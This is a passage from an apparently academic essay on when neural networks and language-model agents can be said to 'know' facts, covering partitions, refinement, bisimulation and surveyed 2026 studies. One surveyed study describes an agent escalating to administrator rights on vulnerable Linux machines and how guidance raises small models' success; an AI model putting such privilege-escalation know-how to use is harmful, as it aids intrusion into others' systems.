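These models were trained specifically for the task. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied three pretrained models without training them further. The largest had 70 billion parameters. Each prompt described the contents of seven boxes, gave instructions to put, remove or move objects, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

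At the last word, linear probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted whether a mentioned object was in the box in question with an accuracy near 0.9, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes that predicted which box each mentioned object was in had an accuracy below 0.3, where guessing gives about 0.12. The box's earlier contents were not readable in earlier layers than its final contents, which is evidence against the model applying the operations one after another across its layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once it's clear which box matters. They also found that the model handles removal with a tag that suppresses the object's name as an answer in general. From this they predicted errors, which they then observed.

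So whether such a model knows where the peach is depends heavily on the choice of local state. Its stored keys and values determine where every object is, but as far as linear probes can show, its vector at the last word determines only what is in the box in question.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests how well current models track states, using only their answers. It ranks tasks by the kind of memory they need. "Aperiodic" tasks need only memory that a new value overwrites, such as the last non-zero signal in the one-unit example network. "Soluble" tasks may also need counters that wrap around, such as the parity of the number of ones. The hardest class includes swaps between variables. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well on aperiodic tasks but fell to chance on the two harder classes when inputs reached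 between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Two models with 7 billion parameters were at chance on the hardest class at every length. Because K depends on every run in the system, any claim that a model knows a variable's value must state a limit on input length, even for the largest models.

### Predicting a process with hidden states

In all these tasks the inputs determine the state, but in a hidden Markov model the observed symbols usually don't. The process moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the hidden state. If several hidden states could have produced the same symbols, an observer who sees only the symbols doesn't know which state the process is in, however finely we divide the observer's own states. The observer can at best assign probabilities to the hidden states, and these probabilities vary continuously.

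In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tested whether clusters of activations still recover the process. X trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states, grouped the activations into four clusters with k-means, and compared the transitions between clusters with the true ones. The table gives the average error, where 0 is a perfect match.

| How much the symbols reveal | Trained network | Untrained network | Random labels |
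| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lot | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| A medium amount | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Little | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

In the easiest case, a network with random weights does almost as well as a trained one, because the input itself reveals so much. A good transition table is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the states, unless an untrained network does clearly worse.

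In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked which algorithm pretrained language models use to predict a sequence in their prompt that was generated by a hidden Markov model. They tested 12 language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 75 hidden Markov models. The language models' predictions generally approached the best possible as the sequence grew longer, but no single known algorithm matched their predictions in every setting.

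They then fitted a linear probe at each layer of Qwen-3-1.7B to predict a quantity that a candidate algorithm would compute, using only the few directions in which the activations varied most. To test whether the model uses that quantity, they replaced the activation, or just the part that the probe uses, with values from another sequence and checked whether the model's prediction changed to match.

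A quantity could be readable from the activations without being used by the model. When the symbols were noisy and the hidden states lasted a long time, the ideal probabilities were readable in the first three layers, but overwriting the activations there did not steer the prediction. A simple table of which symbol tends to follow which was also easy to read, but overwriting it had almost no effect in this setting. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the ideal probabilities were readable, but overwriting failed completely.

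Of the candidate algorithms, a "soft n-gram", which applies weights learned from the prompt to the last n symbols, had the strongest effect overall. Dai and colleagues conclude that pretrained models rely on a finite window of recent symbols instead of performing optimal inference. They ranked only the algorithms they tried, mostly in one model and on artificial sequences, so an untested algorithm might fit better.

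Grouping a model's states by their window of recent symbols gives a finite partition. With four possible symbols and a window of four, there are 4⁴ = 256 windows. The partition is closed because the current window and the next symbol determine the next window. But the window doesn't determine the model's output, which also depends on weights the model has learned from the prompt. These weights take real values and reflect the whole sequence.

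### States relative to a chosen computation

Dai and colleagues had to choose a candidate algorithm before they could test for its states. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, make a similar choice part of the definition of a state. They fix the model's parameters θ, a set of contexts Γ and a target computation f, such as labelling a number positive or negative. Two inputs x and x′ belong to the same type when

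> ρ(f_θ(x; c)) = ρ(f_θ(x′; c)) for every context c in Γ.

Here ρ keeps only the part of the result that matters for f. The definition resembles Nerode equivalence, with contexts in place of continuations.

A type is defined by behaviour. According to the Lifted State Hypothesis, members of a type often also share a reusable component inside the model, called a lifted state. In the simplest version, this component has a filter z and a value φ. An input with representation q activates the component to degree a = σ(z·q), where σ is an increasing function, and the component then adds aφ to the model's internal representation.

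Sharing a component across inputs helps a model generalize, but makes it harder to revise the answer for only some of them. Suppose two inputs' activations of the component differ by at most ε₁ before further training and at most ε₂ after it. The component's contributions for the two inputs then differ by at most ε₁‖φ₁‖ before and ε₂‖φ₂‖ after, so training can change the two contributions by amounts that differ by at most ε₁‖φ₁‖ + ε₂‖φ₂‖. If both inputs keep activating the component about equally, training can't change its effect on one without similarly changing its effect on the other. To revise only one answer, the model has to activate the component differently for the two inputs or compensate elsewhere.

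Park and Choi built the NMR-Type dataset to look for this coupling. In the first stage, the model gets 32 labelled numbers between 1 and 1,000. Multiples of 2 and of 5 are positive, multiples of 3 are negative, and there are no multiples of 4. In the second stage, multiples of 4 appear with the label "negative", alongside examples from the earlier groups with their labels unchanged. Park and Choi taught the task to Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using full fine-tuning, LoRA (which trains a small add-on to the weights) and examples in the prompt.

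After the first stage, the models generally labelled the unseen multiples of 4 positive, in line with the rule for even numbers. The second stage corrected this in most cases, but it also made the models worse on the other even numbers, whose labels had not changed. Accuracy on multiples of 5 fell less, and for one model it rose. Multiples of 5 are also positive, so a general drift towards answering "negative" doesn't explain the whole effect.

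Park and Choi call their evidence behavioural and leave the search for lifted states inside the models to future work. The pattern of errors also has a simpler explanation. The dataset leaves out multiples of 10, so all its multiples of 5 end in 5, while its multiples of 4, like its other even numbers, end in an even digit. A program that copies the label of the most similar-looking number could therefore make the same pattern of errors without having lifted states.

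If types serve as local states, what a model knows depends on the parameters, the contexts and the computation. For example, in a system whose only inputs are the dataset's even numbers, 14 and 16 both get the label "positive" after the first stage and belong to the same type, so the model does not know whether its input is divisible by 4. If the target computation is instead to repeat the number, each number has its own type, so the same model with the same weights knows whether its input is divisible by 4.

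Training can also change what the model knows. If the second stage works perfectly, 14 and 16 get different labels, and the model comes to know whether its input is divisible by 4. If the revision spreads so far that both become negative, they are in one type again, and the model is right about 16 but still does not know that 16 is divisible by 4. Any claim about what a model knows therefore has to specify which version of the weights it is about, and better answers on the revised cases do not show that the model has gained the knowledge.

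### Automata from the traces of agents

A language model can work as an agent by repeatedly choosing an action, such as a search or a file edit, and reading the result. A trace is the record of such a run. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built automata from the traces in twelve public datasets, which cover tasks such as software repair, web browsing and customer service.

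Cho and colleagues first reduce each message to a short label, such as the name of the tool the agent called. They then build a prefix tree and merge all states reached by the same label, so every state except the start state represents only the last label. For example, the machine is in the same state after "user, search, edit, search" as after "user, search". They then drop most transitions that occur only once. They call the result a directly-follows automaton. It is a deterministic version of the directly-follows graph, which process analysts use to record which activities directly follow others.

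The machines have 7 to 43 states and could replay at least 99.7% of the steps in new traces. Across five datasets, knowing the machine's state reduced the average uncertainty about the next activity from 2.44 bits to 0.93. A table of which activity follows which gives practically the same predictions.

Cho and colleagues also predicted which runs would fail, using statistics collected at each state, such as visit counts, message lengths and error rates. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one. AUROC was 0.94 on a customer-service dataset and 0.80 on a software-repair dataset. In a closely matched comparison on the second dataset, sorting the statistics by state raised AUROC only from 0.793 to 0.813, so the statistics predicted failure there almost as well without the automaton.

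On one benchmark, a single machine built from the traces of four language models replayed every model's traces perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the sequence of activities more than the language model does. The perfect replay is weak evidence, because a machine built from all four sets of traces will almost inevitably replay each of them. Stronger evidence is that machines built separately for each model had 80 to 92% of their transitions in common. If Cho and colleagues are right, such a machine describes the software around the model at least as much as the model itself.

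In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) allow states to depend on more than the last activity. They studied an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on Linux machines with known weaknesses, running it 20 times on each of 12 machines. A language model sorted every command and its output into categories. An algorithm called Alergia then merged states of the prefix tree of these category sequences when their continuations looked statistically similar. This produces a Markov chain with a probability for each transition. Two of the chains had 57 and 41 states, and simplified versions that focus on the path to success had seven states each.

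The chains also helped weaker models do the task. In the most successful version, a program followed the chain during a run and suggested one step at a time:

| Help given to the weaker model | Successes in 60 runs, 8 billion parameters | Successes in 60 runs, 14 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Most common successful path | 1 | 7 |
| Short written strategy | 5 | 7 |
| Detailed written strategy | 5 | 13 |
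| One suggestion at a time | 17 | 23 |

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues explain that small models lose track of their place in a multi-step plan. In their setup, the program following the chain stored the useful state, and the small model received only the next hint.

They also say that their method infers latent states in the agent's decision-making. The experiments don't establish this, because a state built from traces summarizes what an observer has recorded, and the agent's own state may contain more or less information. The directly-follows automaton often omits information that the agent has. For example, its state after "user, search, edit, search" doesn't show whether the agent has edited anything. The agent normally has the whole transcript in its context, so its stored keys and values include this information. Earlier activities also affect what happens next. When Cho and colleagues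 added the last few activities to their predictor, the uncertainty fell further, from 0.93 to 0.73 bits.

A trace-based state can also contain a distinction that the agent ignores. Suppose a computer locks an account after the third wrong password. Different things happen after the second and third failures, so with enough data, Alergia would put them in different states, even if the agent never counted its failures and would have chosen the same next command after both. The chain describes the agent and its environment together, so a difference in either can split a state.

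If trace-based states are used as local states, the resulting knowledge belongs to the observer, or to a monitoring program that follows the automaton. To ascribe it to the agent, researchers would need to show that the agent's own state makes the same distinctions. They could start by giving the agent different transcripts that end in the same trace-based state and comparing what it does next. If its choices differ, the agent is using information that the automaton omits.

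## How knowledge verdicts change when states are split or merged

Davis and Morgenstern (1983), in *Epistemic Logic and its Applications*, describe two digital thermometers in a room at 25.87 degrees. One shows whole degrees and the other shows tenths, both rounded down. The first shows 25, so it knows that the temperature is at least 25 and below 26. The second shows 25.8, so it knows everything about the temperature that the first one knows, and more. Ignorance doesn't carry over in the same way, because the first thermometer does not know whether the temperature is above 25.5, but the second does.

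Groupings of activation vectors can differ in the same way. We can isolate the effect of a change of grouping by holding the runs and the basic facts fixed and varying only the partition that supplies the local states. One partition refines another when each cell of the first lies inside a cell of the second.

### Statements that survive every refinement

*Positive Announcements* (van Ditmarsch, French and Hales, 2018) defines positive formulas as those built from basic facts and their negations using only "and", "or" and the knowledge operator K. For example, "the network knows p or knows that p is false" is positive, but "the network does not know p" is not. A formula can be rewritten in this form if every K in it stands under an even number of negations, because those negations cancel.

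> If a positive formula is true at a point under one partition, it is true at that point under every refinement of the partition.

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. Let Π(x) be the set of points that share a cell with x under the coarser partition, and let Π′(x) be the corresponding set under the finer one. Every point in Π′(x) is also in Π(x).

- Basic facts and their negations do not depend on the cells, so they keep their truth values.
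- If two formulas survive the refinement, so do their "and" and "or" combinations.
- Suppose that φ survives, and that Kφ is true at x under the coarser partition. Then φ is true under that partition at every point of Π(x). Because φ survives, it is also true at all those points under the finer partition. They include every point of Π′(x), so Kφ is true at x under the finer partition.

The proof doesn't use closure, so the result also holds when cells don't predict their successors. It holds for several agents too, as long as no agent's partition gets coarser.

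*Positive Announcements* credits Bozzelli and colleagues with a more general version of the result, in which the two models can have different points. Van Ditmarsch and his co-authors add a converse for models in which each agent considers only finitely many points possible at a time. If every positive formula that is true at a point of one model is also true at a point of another, then the second model is a refinement of the first in this general sense. So no weaker relation preserves all positive formulas.

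*To Be Announced* (2020) notes that positive formulas correspond to the universal fragment of first-order logic, which allows claims about "every" object but not about "some" object. This explains the result, because knowledge is a claim about every point in a cell, and a smaller cell has fewer points that could falsify it. Ignorance requires some point in the cell where the fact is false, and a split can move that point to another cell.

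The result extends to groups of agents. A group has distributed knowledge of φ when φ holds at every point where all members have the same local states as now. It has common knowledge of φ when φ holds at every point reachable from the current one by a chain of steps, each between two points that look the same to some member. Making the members' cells smaller can rule out some of the points in either definition but can't add new ones, so refinement preserves both kinds of group knowledge.

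### What a refinement can destroy

The example network has three cells, P, N and Z. In P, the network does not know whether r is true, that is, whether the signal it just received was +1. This holds throughout P, so the network also knows that it does not know. If a monitor receives only the sign of the output and that sign is plus, the network must be in P, so the monitor knows that the network does not know whether r is true.

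Suppose a finer partition separates the histories in P that end in +1 from those that end in 0. The network now knows whether r is true, so it no longer knows that it doesn't know this. The monitor also loses a piece of knowledge, even though its own local states have not changed.

This seems odd, because smaller cells should only add knowledge. The partition model that Robert Aumann introduced into economics helps to explain it. In that model, an agent knows an event E, which is a set of states, in every cell that lies entirely inside E, and K(E) is the union of those cells. According to *Knowledge without partition*, the operator K has three properties: it preserves intersections, the agent knows only what is true, and an agent who doesn't know E knows that it doesn't. Conversely, any operator with these properties comes from some partition.

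For a fixed event E, splitting cells can only enlarge K(E). But the sentence "the network does not know whether r" describes a different event under each partition. It is true at every point in P under the three cells and at no point under the finer partition, although the network still knows that it is at one of the points in P.

Some specifications contain both kinds of statement. Lomuscio and Penczek discuss a protocol in which three cryptographers learn whether one of them has paid for dinner, without learning who. Each flips a coin that only they and one neighbour can see, then announces whether the two coins they can see match. Anyone who paid announces the opposite. If the number of "different" announcements is odd, a cryptographer who didn't pay should know that one of the other two did, but not which one. Suppose this cryptographer also peeks at the third coin, which refines their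 local state. They still know that someone else paid, but the payer is no longer anonymous to them, because the third coin shows which announcement was false.

### Splitting the cell P

In the example network, the values that the network can reach in P fall into three separate ranges:

| Cell | Range | How the network enters it | Is r true? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | [0.76, 0.901] | +1 received in N | yes |
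| B | [0.909, 0.965] | 0 received in P | no |
| C | [0.995, 1] | +1 received in P or Z | yes |

From any of these cells, a +1 leads to C, a 0 leads to B and a −1 leads to N. From N, a +1 leads to A. The five cells A, B, C, N and Z therefore form a closed partition. With these cells as local states, the network knows r in A and C, and knows that r is false in B. In A it also knows that the last non-zero signal before the current one was −1.

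All three cells output a plus sign, and any given signal takes all three to the same next cell, so no future output depends on the differences between them. The behavioural quotient therefore merges them back into P, and the network no longer counts as knowing r. The activation still encodes r, but the network never uses that information to produce an output.

Rough set theory, a method of data analysis, measures how much such a merger hides. Pawlak's *Granularity of Knowledge, Indiscernibility and Rough Sets* groups objects that look the same given the available information into "granules". The lower approximation of a set is the union of all granules entirely inside it, which is the same as Aumann's K(E). The upper approximation is the union of all granules that overlap the set. The boundary region, the difference between the two, contains the objects whose membership can't be determined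 from the available information.

The objects here are the nine possible histories of two signals, and the set is the three that end in +1. Under the three-cell partition, P contains those three histories and also (+1, 0), so the lower approximation is empty and the boundary consists of the four histories in P. Under the five-cell partition, A contains one history, B one and C two. The lower approximation is then exactly the three histories that end in +1, and the boundary is empty. Pawlak's degree of dependency, the share of objects that can be classified with certainty from their cells, rises from 5/9 to 1.

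Pawlak also assigns each object a degree of membership, the fraction of its granule that belongs to the set. Splitting a granule preserves knowledge, which requires a degree of 1, but it can lower a smaller degree. For the history (+1, 0), the degree falls from 3/4 in P to 0 in its refinement B. The monotonicity result therefore fails if an analyst weakens K to "true in most of the granule".

The two theories also share a logic, S5, which is the standard logic of K and, according to Balbiani, Iliev and Vakarelov, the natural modal logic of Pawlak's approximation spaces. They add that S5 cannot express that a space has exactly n granules, so statements about knowledge alone can't determine the number of abstract states.

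### How much history the exact state contains

We can keep splitting cells until each contains a single activation value. In the example network, that value determines the whole history of signals except for the number of zeros before the first non-zero signal.

To recover the history, we run the network backwards. If h is 0, every signal so far was 0, because a non-zero signal takes the network to P or N and it never returns to 0. If h is positive, it lies in A, B or C, and the cell tells us the last signal x: +1 for A and C, and 0 for B. Negative values lie in the mirror images of these cells, with the signs of the signals reversed. Since tanh has an inverse, artanh, the previous state was

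(artanh(h) − 3x) / 2.

Repeating this step leads back to the state 0. For example, if h is about 0.911, it lies in B, so the last signal was 0 and the previous state was about 0.766. That state lies in A, so the signal before that was +1, received in a state of about −0.995. This state lies in the mirror image of C, so the signal that led to it was −1, received in a state of exactly 0. The history was therefore −1, +1, 0, possibly with some zeros in front.

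Under the finest partition, the network therefore knows every fact that the history fixes, except those that depend on the number of leading zeros. It knows how many +1 signals it has received, and so whether that number is odd, but not how many signals it has received in total. The example network's single number records almost the complete history, which is one end of the range that Halpern and Moses described for processors.

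All this assumes exact arithmetic. A −1 followed by six +1 signals leads to a state that differs by only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ from the state after seven +1 signals, while neighbouring 64-bit numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart. A computer will usually store the same number for both states, and the network then no longer knows what its first signal was.

Transformers have a similar property. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely give different final vectors at the last position. Their proof covers transformers with smooth components, a finite vocabulary and a limited context. Fix two prompts and consider the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set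 of weights with no volume. Some choice of weights separates the two prompts, so the function isn't zero for all weights. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different vectors with probability one. Training preserves this property because gradient descent can't map a region of weight space onto a set with no volume.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of collision tests on six language models and found no collisions. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the prompt from one layer's vectors at every position by trying candidate words until one reproduces the next vector. The theorem has exceptions, such as two vocabulary items with identical embeddings. Rounding the vectors to a few possible values can also create collisions.

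The earlier example of a transformer with the same final vector after aa and bb is therefore exceptional in exact arithmetic, although the two vectors may be so close that any practical clustering would merge them. If its local states are its exact final vectors, a typical transformer knows every fact that its prompt determines, as it does when they are all its stored keys and values. Only one text fits a given set of vectors, but *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the difficulty is computing that text efficiently.

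In transformers, as in the example network, containing a fact is different from using it. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes stored hidden states as a functionally lossless copy of the user's input. It uses a separate quantity, the Fisher information, to measure how sensitive the next-word probabilities are to small changes in a hidden state in each direction. A fact that shows up only in directions with no Fisher information would resemble r, at least with respect to the next word.

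### Robust verdicts

A knowledge verdict is robust when it is the same under every abstraction in a stated family. Hardly any verdict is robust if the family includes every possible partition. A natural choice is the family of closed partitions that never group states with different outputs. Its coarsest member is the behavioural quotient, and its finest has one cell for each exact state.

Because of the monotonicity result, checking a positive formula under the behavioural quotient and under the exact states is enough to tell whether its verdict depends on the partition. If the formula is true under the quotient, it is true under every other member of the family, because they all refine the quotient. If it is false under the exact states, it is false under every member, because truth under any partition would imply truth under the exact states. If it is false under the quotient and true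 under the exact states, the verdict depends on the partition.

The table applies these checks to the example network after the signals +1, +1:

| Fact | Known under P, N, Z? | Known from the exact value? | Result for the family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The last non-zero signal was +1 (p) | yes | yes | robust knowledge |
| The signal just received was +1 (r) | no | yes | depends on the partition |
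| The network has received exactly two signals | no | no | robust ignorance |

Robust ignorance is harder to establish than robust knowledge. An analyst can establish robust knowledge using the coarsest description that predicts the outputs, but robust ignorance requires two points with exactly the same activation values, one where the fact is true and one where it is false. Such pairs are rare when the exact state contains nearly the whole history. In the example network, they exist only for facts that the history doesn't settle, such as the next signal, or for facts that depend on the leading zeros.

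Van Ditmarsch and colleagues make a similar point about communication protocols, where knowledge of basic facts is stable but its absence is "fragile" and usually hard to verify. Proving that someone doesn't know a fact requires assuming that no hidden message reached them. For a neural network, it requires assuming that no difference between activations has been overlooked. This is why Halpern and Moses use complete histories in impossibility proofs. If processors lack the knowledge needed for an action even with their complete histories, they generally can't perform it.

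Robustness also depends on how precisely we read the outputs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues from hidden states to output distributions, with a similar caveat about finite precision. If the exact probabilities count as a language model's output, each cell of its behavioural quotient then contains one history. The quotient is the finest partition, so every verdict is robust, but the model trivially knows everything its prompt determines. If only the most likely next word counts as the output, the quotient is much coarser and a claim of robust knowledge is more informative.

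The two checks don't work for every formula, because one that mixes knowledge and ignorance can get the same verdict at both ends of the family and a different one in between. For example, let s be the fact that the signal before the last one was +1, and consider the statement "the network knows whether r if and only if it knows whether s". After +1, +1, this is true under P, N and Z, because the network knows neither, and true under the exact states, because it knows both. But it is false under the five cells, where the network knows r but not whether s is true, since a single +1 also leads to C.

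Researchers also compare many partitions that are incomparable, meaning that neither refines the other. For example, a grid that divides each unit's range into two equal intervals has a boundary at the midpoint. A grid with four equal intervals keeps that boundary and so refines the first grid, but a grid with three does not. Similarly, k-means clusters for k = 6 rarely fit inside those for k = 5. Switching between incomparable partitions can add some knowledge ascriptions and remove others.

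Davis and Morgenstern give the example of a thermometer that rounds to the nearest degree. At 25.87 degrees it shows 26, so it knows that the temperature is at least 25.5. The thermometer that rounds down does not know this, but it knows that the temperature is below 26, which the first does not. Intersecting the cells of the two partitions gives a common refinement, which preserves what either one knows and adds facts that neither knows alone. Here, the added fact is that the temperature is at least 25.5 and below 26. If both partitions are closed, so is the common refinement, because two states that share a cell in both partitions will still do so after the next input.

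Robustness across partitions requires much less than common knowledge between agents who use them. Both thermometers know that the temperature is between 25 and 26.5, so this verdict is robust across their two partitions. But the first knows only that the second shows 25 or 26, and the range of possible readings widens with each further step of "knows that the other knows", until they have no common knowledge about the temperature.

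### Changing the runs

If the partition stays fixed while the set of runs changes, adding runs can remove knowledge of a non-epistemic fact but can't create it. To be known, the fact must hold at every point in the agent's cell, and new runs can add points to that cell but can't take any away. Removing runs preserves all positive formulas at the points that remain, by the same argument as before.

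Halpern's *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* gives a minimal example with two variables, x and y. The agent's local state is the value of y, which starts at 0, and x belongs to the environment. The agent never knows that x = 0 if x can start at any natural number, but always knows it if x can only start at 0.

The example network behaves the same way. If no run contains the signal 0, the last signal before every point in P is +1, and the network knows r in P even with only three cells. If we add one run that begins +1, 0, the network no longer knows r anywhere in P. Adding runs can also create knowledge of ignorance. The monitor that sees a plus sign now knows that the network doesn't know whether r is true.

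These comparisons assume that adding runs leaves the old ones unchanged, which is true of a network with fixed weights. The assumption can be false for programs that test their own knowledge, which are the subject of Halpern's paper. The program in the paper's example increases y whenever the agent knows that x = 0. If x can start at any number, y stays at 0 forever, but if x can only start at 0, y increases at every step. Restricting the starting states therefore produces a run that did not exist before.

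Adding a run can also create ignorance that no partition of the activation values removes. Suppose we add one run in which the example network starts at tanh(3), about 0.995, instead of 0. Before the first signal of that run, r counts as false. But the network reaches the same value when it starts at 0 and receives a single +1, and then r is true. So the network doesn't know r after a single +1, however finely we divide its states.

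## Quotients that preserve every statement about knowledge

When cells A, B and C of the example network merged into P, the network lost its knowledge of r, the fact that the signal just received was +1. Other mergers don't change the truth of any statement about knowledge, including statements about ignorance and about what one agent knows of another's knowledge. An analyst who finds such a merger can study the smaller system and apply the results to the larger one. The standard tool for finding these mergers is bisimulation, which pairs points that have the same facts and whose neighboring points can be paired in the same way.

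### Bisimulation with time and knowledge

Let M and M′ be two systems, or one system taken twice. Write x → y when y comes one step after x, and x ~ᵢ y when agent i has the same local state at x and y. A pairing of points of M with points of M′ is a temporal-epistemic bisimulation if the following hold whenever it pairs x with x′:

- **Facts:** the same basic facts hold at x and x′.
- **Steps:** if x → y, then x′ → y′ for some y′ paired with y. Conversely, if x′ → y′, then x → y for some y paired with y′.
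- **Knowledge:** for every agent i, if x ~ᵢ y, then x′ ~ᵢ y′ for some y′ paired with y. Conversely, if x′ ~ᵢ y′, then x ~ᵢ y for some y paired with y′.

Two points are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs them. The definition applies to points, each of which has only one next step, along its own run, and also to global states, which can have several. Model checkers, programs that test formulas on a system, usually work with global states.

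Without the clause for steps, this is the textbook definition in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015). *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems* (2013) uses all three clauses, for systems whose states are databases. The main result is a preservation theorem:

Bisimilar points satisfy the same formulas built from basic facts using "not", "and", the knowledge operators, and temporal operators such as "next" and "until".

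The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. The clause for facts covers the basic facts, and "not" and "and" are immediate. The clause for steps covers "next". Applying that clause repeatedly matches whole runs, which covers "until".

For knowledge, suppose x and x′ are paired and Kᵢψ holds at x. Take any y′ with x′ ~ᵢ y′. By the knowledge clause, x ~ᵢ y for some y paired with y′. Since Kᵢψ holds at x, ψ holds at y, and by the induction hypothesis ψ holds at y′. This is true of every such y′, so Kᵢψ holds at x′. The argument from x′ to x is the same, using the other half of the clause.

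*Modal Logic for Simulation, Refinement, and Mutual Ignorance* (van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues, 2025) studies the weaker relations that result from keeping the clause for facts and only one half of the clause for knowledge. If every y′ in M′ must have a match in M, but not the reverse, M′ is a refinement of M, and its agents may be better informed than those in M. The proof from x to x′ needs only this half, so positive formulas stay true under refinement. With only the other half, the agents in M′ may be less informed. Preserving formulas that mix knowledge and ignorance requires both halves.

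Aldini (2024), in *A process algebraic framework for multi-agent dynamic epistemic systems*, proves the converse, that states which satisfy the same formulas are bisimilar, if each state has finitely many next steps and finitely many alternatives that an agent can't rule out. Aldini's logic has no formulas about knowing the future, but for finite systems the converse also holds with the definition above.

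The theorem can fail for a richer language. In an example from *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems*, one system counts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and another alternates between 1 and 0. They are bisimilar in a sense that ignores which number a state contains, but the sentence "a number that has appeared never appears again" is true only of the first. Similarly, the sentence "the network's activation never takes the same value twice" can't be true of an infinite run through finitely many abstract states.

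### Merging points and merging local states

"Merging states" can mean two different operations, and only one of them preserves knowledge automatically.

One operation merges whole points, turning each class of bisimilar points into a single point of a new system, the quotient. One class follows another if some member of the first follows some member of the second. Two classes are indistinguishable to an agent if some member of one is indistinguishable to that agent from some member of the other.

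Pairing each point with its group gives a bisimulation between the original model and the quotient, so every formula keeps its truth value. If x ~ᵢ y, their groups are indistinguishable by construction. Conversely, if the groups of x and y are indistinguishable, then x₀ ~ᵢ y₀ for some x₀ in the group of x and some y₀ in the group of y. Since x is bisimilar to x₀, there is a point z with x ~ᵢ z that is bisimilar to y₀, so z is in the group of y. The same argument works for steps.

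The other operation keeps all the points and merges an agent's local states, so the agent can no longer tell some of them apart. This is what happens when an analyst replaces activation vectors with cells, or small cells with larger ones. It changes the indistinguishability relation itself, so it needs a separate condition:

Merging an agent's local states l and l′ does not change the truth value of any formula if every point where the agent is in l has a bisimilar point where it is in l′, and vice versa.

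"Bisimilar" here refers to the system before the merger. For the proof, pair a point of the old system with a point of the merged one whenever the two are bisimilar in the old system. Every point is then paired with itself, so it is enough to show that this pairing is a bisimulation. The merger doesn't affect the facts, the steps or the other agents. That leaves the knowledge clause for the agent itself:

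- From old to merged, the matches that worked before still work, because the merger only adds indistinguishable pairs.
- From merged to old, suppose that x is paired with x′, and that the agent can't distinguish x′ from y′ after the merger. If it couldn't before either, the old match works. Otherwise one of the two points has local state l and the other l′, say x′ has l and y′ has l′. By the condition, some point z with local state l is bisimilar to y′. The agent has the same local state at x′ and z, so the old clause gives a point y that it can't distinguish from x and that is bisimilar to z. Then y is also bisimilar to y′, as required.

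The same proof works for merging any number of local states at once.

In a finite system the condition is also necessary. Suppose a point x in l has no bisimilar point in l′. By the converse of the preservation theorem, for each point in l′ some formula is true at x and false at that point. The conjunction φ of these formulas is true at x and false throughout l′, so in l′ the agent knows that φ is false. After the merger, either φ has become false at x or the agent no longer knows that φ is false, so the truth value of some formula has changed.

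### Which cells of the example network can merge

Let the network's local states be the five cells A, B, C, N and Z, and let p (the last non-zero signal was +1) be the only basic fact. For any point in A, there are points in B and C with the same signals still to come, because every sequence of signals is a run. At all three points p is true, and at each later step p has the same truth value in all three runs, because a given signal takes A, B and C to the same cell.

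The indistinguishable points match as well. Another point in A may have different future signals, but B and C also contain points with those signals. The three cells therefore satisfy the condition, and merging them does not change the truth value of any formula about p, however many knowledge operators it contains.

If r is a basic fact too, no point in B matches a point in A or C, because r is false in B and true in the other two. Merging B with either of them destroys knowledge of r. But A and C can still merge, which gives the four-cell partition from the discussion of closed groupings. A third fact can separate these as well:

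| Basic facts | Which of A, B and C can merge |
| --- | --- |
| p | all three |
| p and r | A with C |
| p, r, and "the output has just changed from minus to plus" | none |

The output has just changed from minus to plus at every point in A and at no point in C.

So whether a merger is harmless depends on which facts the language can express. The choice of language can also permit more merging than the behavioural quotient does. If p is the only basic fact, N and Z can merge, because in both cells p is false and becomes true at the next +1. They can merge even though the network outputs a minus sign in N and zero in Z. If the sign of the output is a basic fact, N and Z must stay separate.

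*Abstraction for Epistemic Model Checking of Dining Cryptographers-based Protocols* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010) makes this dependence explicit by defining bisimulation relative to a chosen set of variables and agents. It studies protocols that repeatedly use the dining cryptographers' method of announcing a message anonymously. It proves that replacing the coin flips with a trusted third party who makes the announcements doesn't change the truth of any formula in the language shared by the two systems. The simpler system has no coins, so the shared language must exclude them, just as the language must exclude r when A, B and C are merged. The replacement made model checking several orders of magnitude faster.

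### Why matching steps and outputs is not enough

Suppose a coin shows heads or tails for a whole run, and a camera pointed at it is on or off for the whole run. The camera's local state is a picture of the coin if the camera is on, and blank if it is off. The camera has no output, and the only basic fact is that the coin shows heads.

The points "heads, camera on" and "heads, camera off" agree that the coin shows heads, on the outputs and on everything that happens later, so a bisimulation without the knowledge clause would pair them. But the camera knows that the coin shows heads at the first point and not at the second. Suppose we merge these two points, and likewise the two for tails. Each merged point then includes a case where the camera is blank, so the camera can't distinguish them and never knows in the quotient how the coin lies.

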